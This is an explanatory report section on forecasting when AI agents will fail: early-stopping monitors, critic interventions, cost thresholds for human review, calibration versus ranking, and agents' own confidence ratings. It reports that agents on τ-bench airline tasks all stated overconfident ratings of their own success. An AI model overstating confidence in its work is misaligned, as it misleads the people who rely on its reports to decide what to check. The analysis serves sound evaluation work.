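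Stopping runs that were likely to fail was much less useful than choosing tasks by their expected success. In a test of Laguna on 250 tasks, a policy that only stopped runs, judging each one after five turns, solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than a policy that only chose tasks. Doing both solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than choosing tasks alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In simulations with better monitors, stopping Laguna's runs began to help once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. For Qwen3-Coder, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, perhaps because a policy that chooses tasks well already avoids most of the runs worth stopping.

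The requirement is so high partly because of false alarms. Suppose a monitor's scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for failing and successful runs. If its AUROC is 0.55, a threshold that stops half of the failing runs also stops 43% of the successful ones. If its AUROC is 0.90, the same threshold stops about 3.5% of them.

These results come from recorded runs and from stopping runs early, so they don't show that monitoring is never useful. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a system, FailFast–RestartSmart, that reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% by restarting unpromising runs. It raises no alarms during the first 20 steps, which fits the finding that failures become easier to recognize later.

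A correct warning can still do harm if the agent responds badly to it. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a small critic model estimated the probability that the agent would fail during each run. When the estimate exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its prompt. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, but on HotpotQA its interventions cut the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64.0% to 38.5% at best. The AUROC came from pooled runs of only 21 tasks, so it may partly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks.

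Vasudev and colleagues give a condition for when intervening helps. Let p be the agent's failure rate without the critic, r the share of failing runs that the interventions rescue, and d the share of successful runs that they spoil. The success rate changes by

pr − (1 − p)d

which is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervening should help only an agent that fails more than 82% of the time. The agent, built on Qwen3-8B, failed 89% of the time. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best intervention raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%, a real but small gain for an agent that still failed nearly every task.

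### Four responses to a flag

A flag is a warning attached to a task whose predicted risk of failure exceeds a chosen threshold. The user can respond by allowing more attempts, switching to a stronger model, having a person review the work, or declining the task.

Extra attempts help most on tasks of medium difficulty, for the same reason that flips are most common there. If attempts are independent, the chance that the first fails and the second succeeds is 25% for a task the agent solves half the time, but 9% for one it solves 10% or 90% of the time. On 41% of the 500 coding tasks, Laguna's ten attempts included both successes and failures. Extra attempts made no difference on the other 59%, where all ten had the same outcome.

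The user also needs a way to recognize the successful attempt, such as a set of tests. A majority vote would fail on tasks like the Alice problems. A second attempt doesn't help if the agent can't undo the first.

Switching to a stronger model is worthwhile only if that model does better on the flagged tasks. Suppose each failure costs 200. If the usual model fails a task 40% of the time and the stronger one 10%, switching saves 60 on average. If the failure rates are 90% and 85%, it saves only 10, which may be less than the extra cost of the stronger model. A model can have a higher overall score without doing much better on the flagged tasks, because the same tasks are often hard for different models. The success rates of Laguna and Qwen3.6 on the 500 shared tasks had a correlation of 0.86.

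To choose between human review and declining the task, suppose a success is worth 100 and an uncaught failure costs 200. A review costs 30 and catches every failure but doesn't repair the work. Running the agent costs almost nothing. If p is the chance of failure, the expected values are as follows.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Run the agent without review | 100(1 − p) − 200p = 100 − 300p |
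| Run the agent and review the work | 100(1 − p) − 30 = 70 − 100p |
| Decline the task | 0 |

Running the agent without review is best when the risk of failure, p, is below 15%, review is best from 15% to 70%, and declining the task is best above 70%. The 15% threshold doesn't depend on the value of a success. A review saves 200p on average and costs 30, so it is worthwhile when p is greater than 30/200, or 15%. If reviewers catch only 80% of failures, the threshold rises to 30 / (0.8 × 200), or about 19%.

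Reviewers' time may limit the number of reviews more than money does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends converting any threshold into the number of cases people will have to handle. If a company receives 2,000 requests a week and 30% exceed the threshold, it needs 600 reviews a week. If its staff have time for only 200, they should review the 200 riskiest requests, assuming all failures are about equally serious. The guide also recommends that reviewers judge each case before seeing the agent's recommendation, which should make it harder to approve work out of habit.

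### Why a good ranking is not enough

A threshold of 15% works only if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that tasks with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, fail about 20% of the time. Suppose a company has 100 tasks at each of four levels of risk. The last two columns show forecasts that are always half or double the real risk.

| Real risk | Average cost without review | Cost with review | Halved forecast | Doubled forecast |
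|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 30 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 20 | 30 | 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 40 | 30 | 10% | 40% |
| 40% | 80 | 30 | 20% | 80% |

With accurate forecasts, the company reviews the tasks with a risk of 20% or 40%, and its expected cost for all 400 tasks is 9,000. With the halved forecasts, it reviews only the riskiest 100 tasks. With the doubled forecasts, it reviews every task with a real risk of 10% or more. Either mistake raises the expected cost to 10,000. All three sets of forecasts rank the tasks in the same order, so they have the same AUROC.

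Calibration is not enough either. The average risk over the 400 tasks is 18.75%, so a forecast of 18.75% for every task is perfectly calibrated. But using it means reviewing all 400, which costs 12,000, compared with 15,000 for reviewing none.

If the company can review only a fixed number of tasks, a good ranking is enough. Otherwise, it has to use the results of past tasks to correct its forecasts. Existing forecasts for agents may need a lot of correction. Lee and colleagues' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were off by an average of 25 percentage points, which is more than the 15% threshold itself.

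### The agent's own confidence

Asking the agent how confident it is doesn't require a separate predictor. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, when it could look back over its complete record. Because the rating comes after the work, it can help decide whether a person should check the result, but not whether the agent should start. It also comes too late to prevent harm from actions the agent has already taken.

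The calibration score for the answers is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, and the discrimination score is the AUROC. An agent that is 90% confident about every task but solves only 60% of them has a calibration score of 0.7.

Princeton University's tracker gives the 15 agents calibration scores from 0.36 to 0.93 and AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent had a calibration score of 0.80, but its AUROC of 0.54 tied for the lowest, so its confidence was almost useless for choosing which results to check.

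The results also depended on the kind of task. On GAIA, most agents were somewhat more accurate on the tasks they were more confident about. Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated there, and Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, all the agents were overconfident, and for most of them, selecting the most confident results was no better than selecting at random. With only 26 airline tasks, the test could easily have missed a weak relationship between confidence and accuracy. Newer models were generally better calibrated on both benchmarks, but on GAIA their discrimination had not clearly improved and was sometimes worse.

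Even a moderate difference in discrimination can greatly reduce the amount of review needed. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each agent, then tested it on the other half. Cases below the threshold would go to a clinician, and the agent and clinician together had to be right at least 76% of the time.

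| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The two agents were almost equally accurate on their own, but Claude Sonnet 5 needed about a quarter less review and still gave a better result. Both systems exceeded the target because the thresholds included a safety margin. An agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no threshold met the target without sending every case to review.

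Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, whichever cases they received, but no clinician reviewed the cases in this study. Real reviewers might do worse, since the cases that an agent is unsure about may also be hard for people. The thresholds would still meet the target if reviewers were right at least 68% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4.

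### Failures without a flag

Some unflagged tasks fail even when the forecasts are accurate. In the 400-task example, the company leaves 200 tasks unreviewed and 15 of them fail, which is a fifth of all the failures. The agents in the clinical study were wrong on 16.3% to 25.5% of cases even in the half they were most confident about. Such failures may be harder to notice later, because people may trust unflagged work more than they would if there were no flags.

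Missing a fifth of the failures is acceptable in the example because each one costs 200. If a failure could delete a customer database and cost 20,000, the risk of failure that justifies a review costing 30 would fall to 0.15%. A tester would need about 2,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the risk is that low. Requiring a person to approve every such action is more practical than trying to predict which ones will go wrong.

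*AskALCF* (2026) describes a support system that follows this approach for users of high-performance computers. A person must review every reply to a support ticket, every change to the system's stored knowledge and every repair it generates. The paper notes that confidence thresholds are hard to apply when confidence isn't calibrated to correctness.

### Old flags and unfamiliar requests

Flags can become outdated when a company changes its model. If a new model halves the risk of every task, the old forecasts are twice as high as they should be, like the doubled forecasts in the table, and people review work that no longer needs it. The ranking of the tasks may stay useful for longer. In the budget experiments, success rates from a different model helped with Qwen3.6. But with Qwen3-Coder and a budget of 2 million tokens, a policy that used success rates from the Llama 3 models solved 46.1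 tasks, compared with 52.5 for a policy that started without any. The Llama models had also used a different scaffold and mostly different tasks.

Chatrath and colleagues recommend rerunning the evaluation whenever the agent, its tools or the kind of case changes substantially. If only the cost of a failure or a review changes, the company can recalculate the threshold from the existing results.

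Forecasts can be wrong if users word their requests differently from the benchmark, even if the agent stays the same. Benchmarks mostly state each task once, in careful language, while users may write in a hurry. The median prompt-robustness score in the Rabanser study was 0.87, so an agent that solves 90% of a group of tasks in their original wording might solve about 78% when users phrase them casually. The risk of failure would rise from 10% to 22%, past the 15% threshold.

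Testing many wordings can cause the opposite error if some of them are rare in practice. Suppose an agent fails 5% of the time with a common wording and 45% of the time with an unusual one. If a test uses the two wordings equally often, the estimated risk is 25%, and the task is flagged for review. If only 2% of users choose the unusual wording, the real risk is 5.8%, and most of the reviews are unnecessary. A company can avoid both errors by calibrating its forecasts on a random sample of its users' requests, in which each wording appears about as often as it does in practice.
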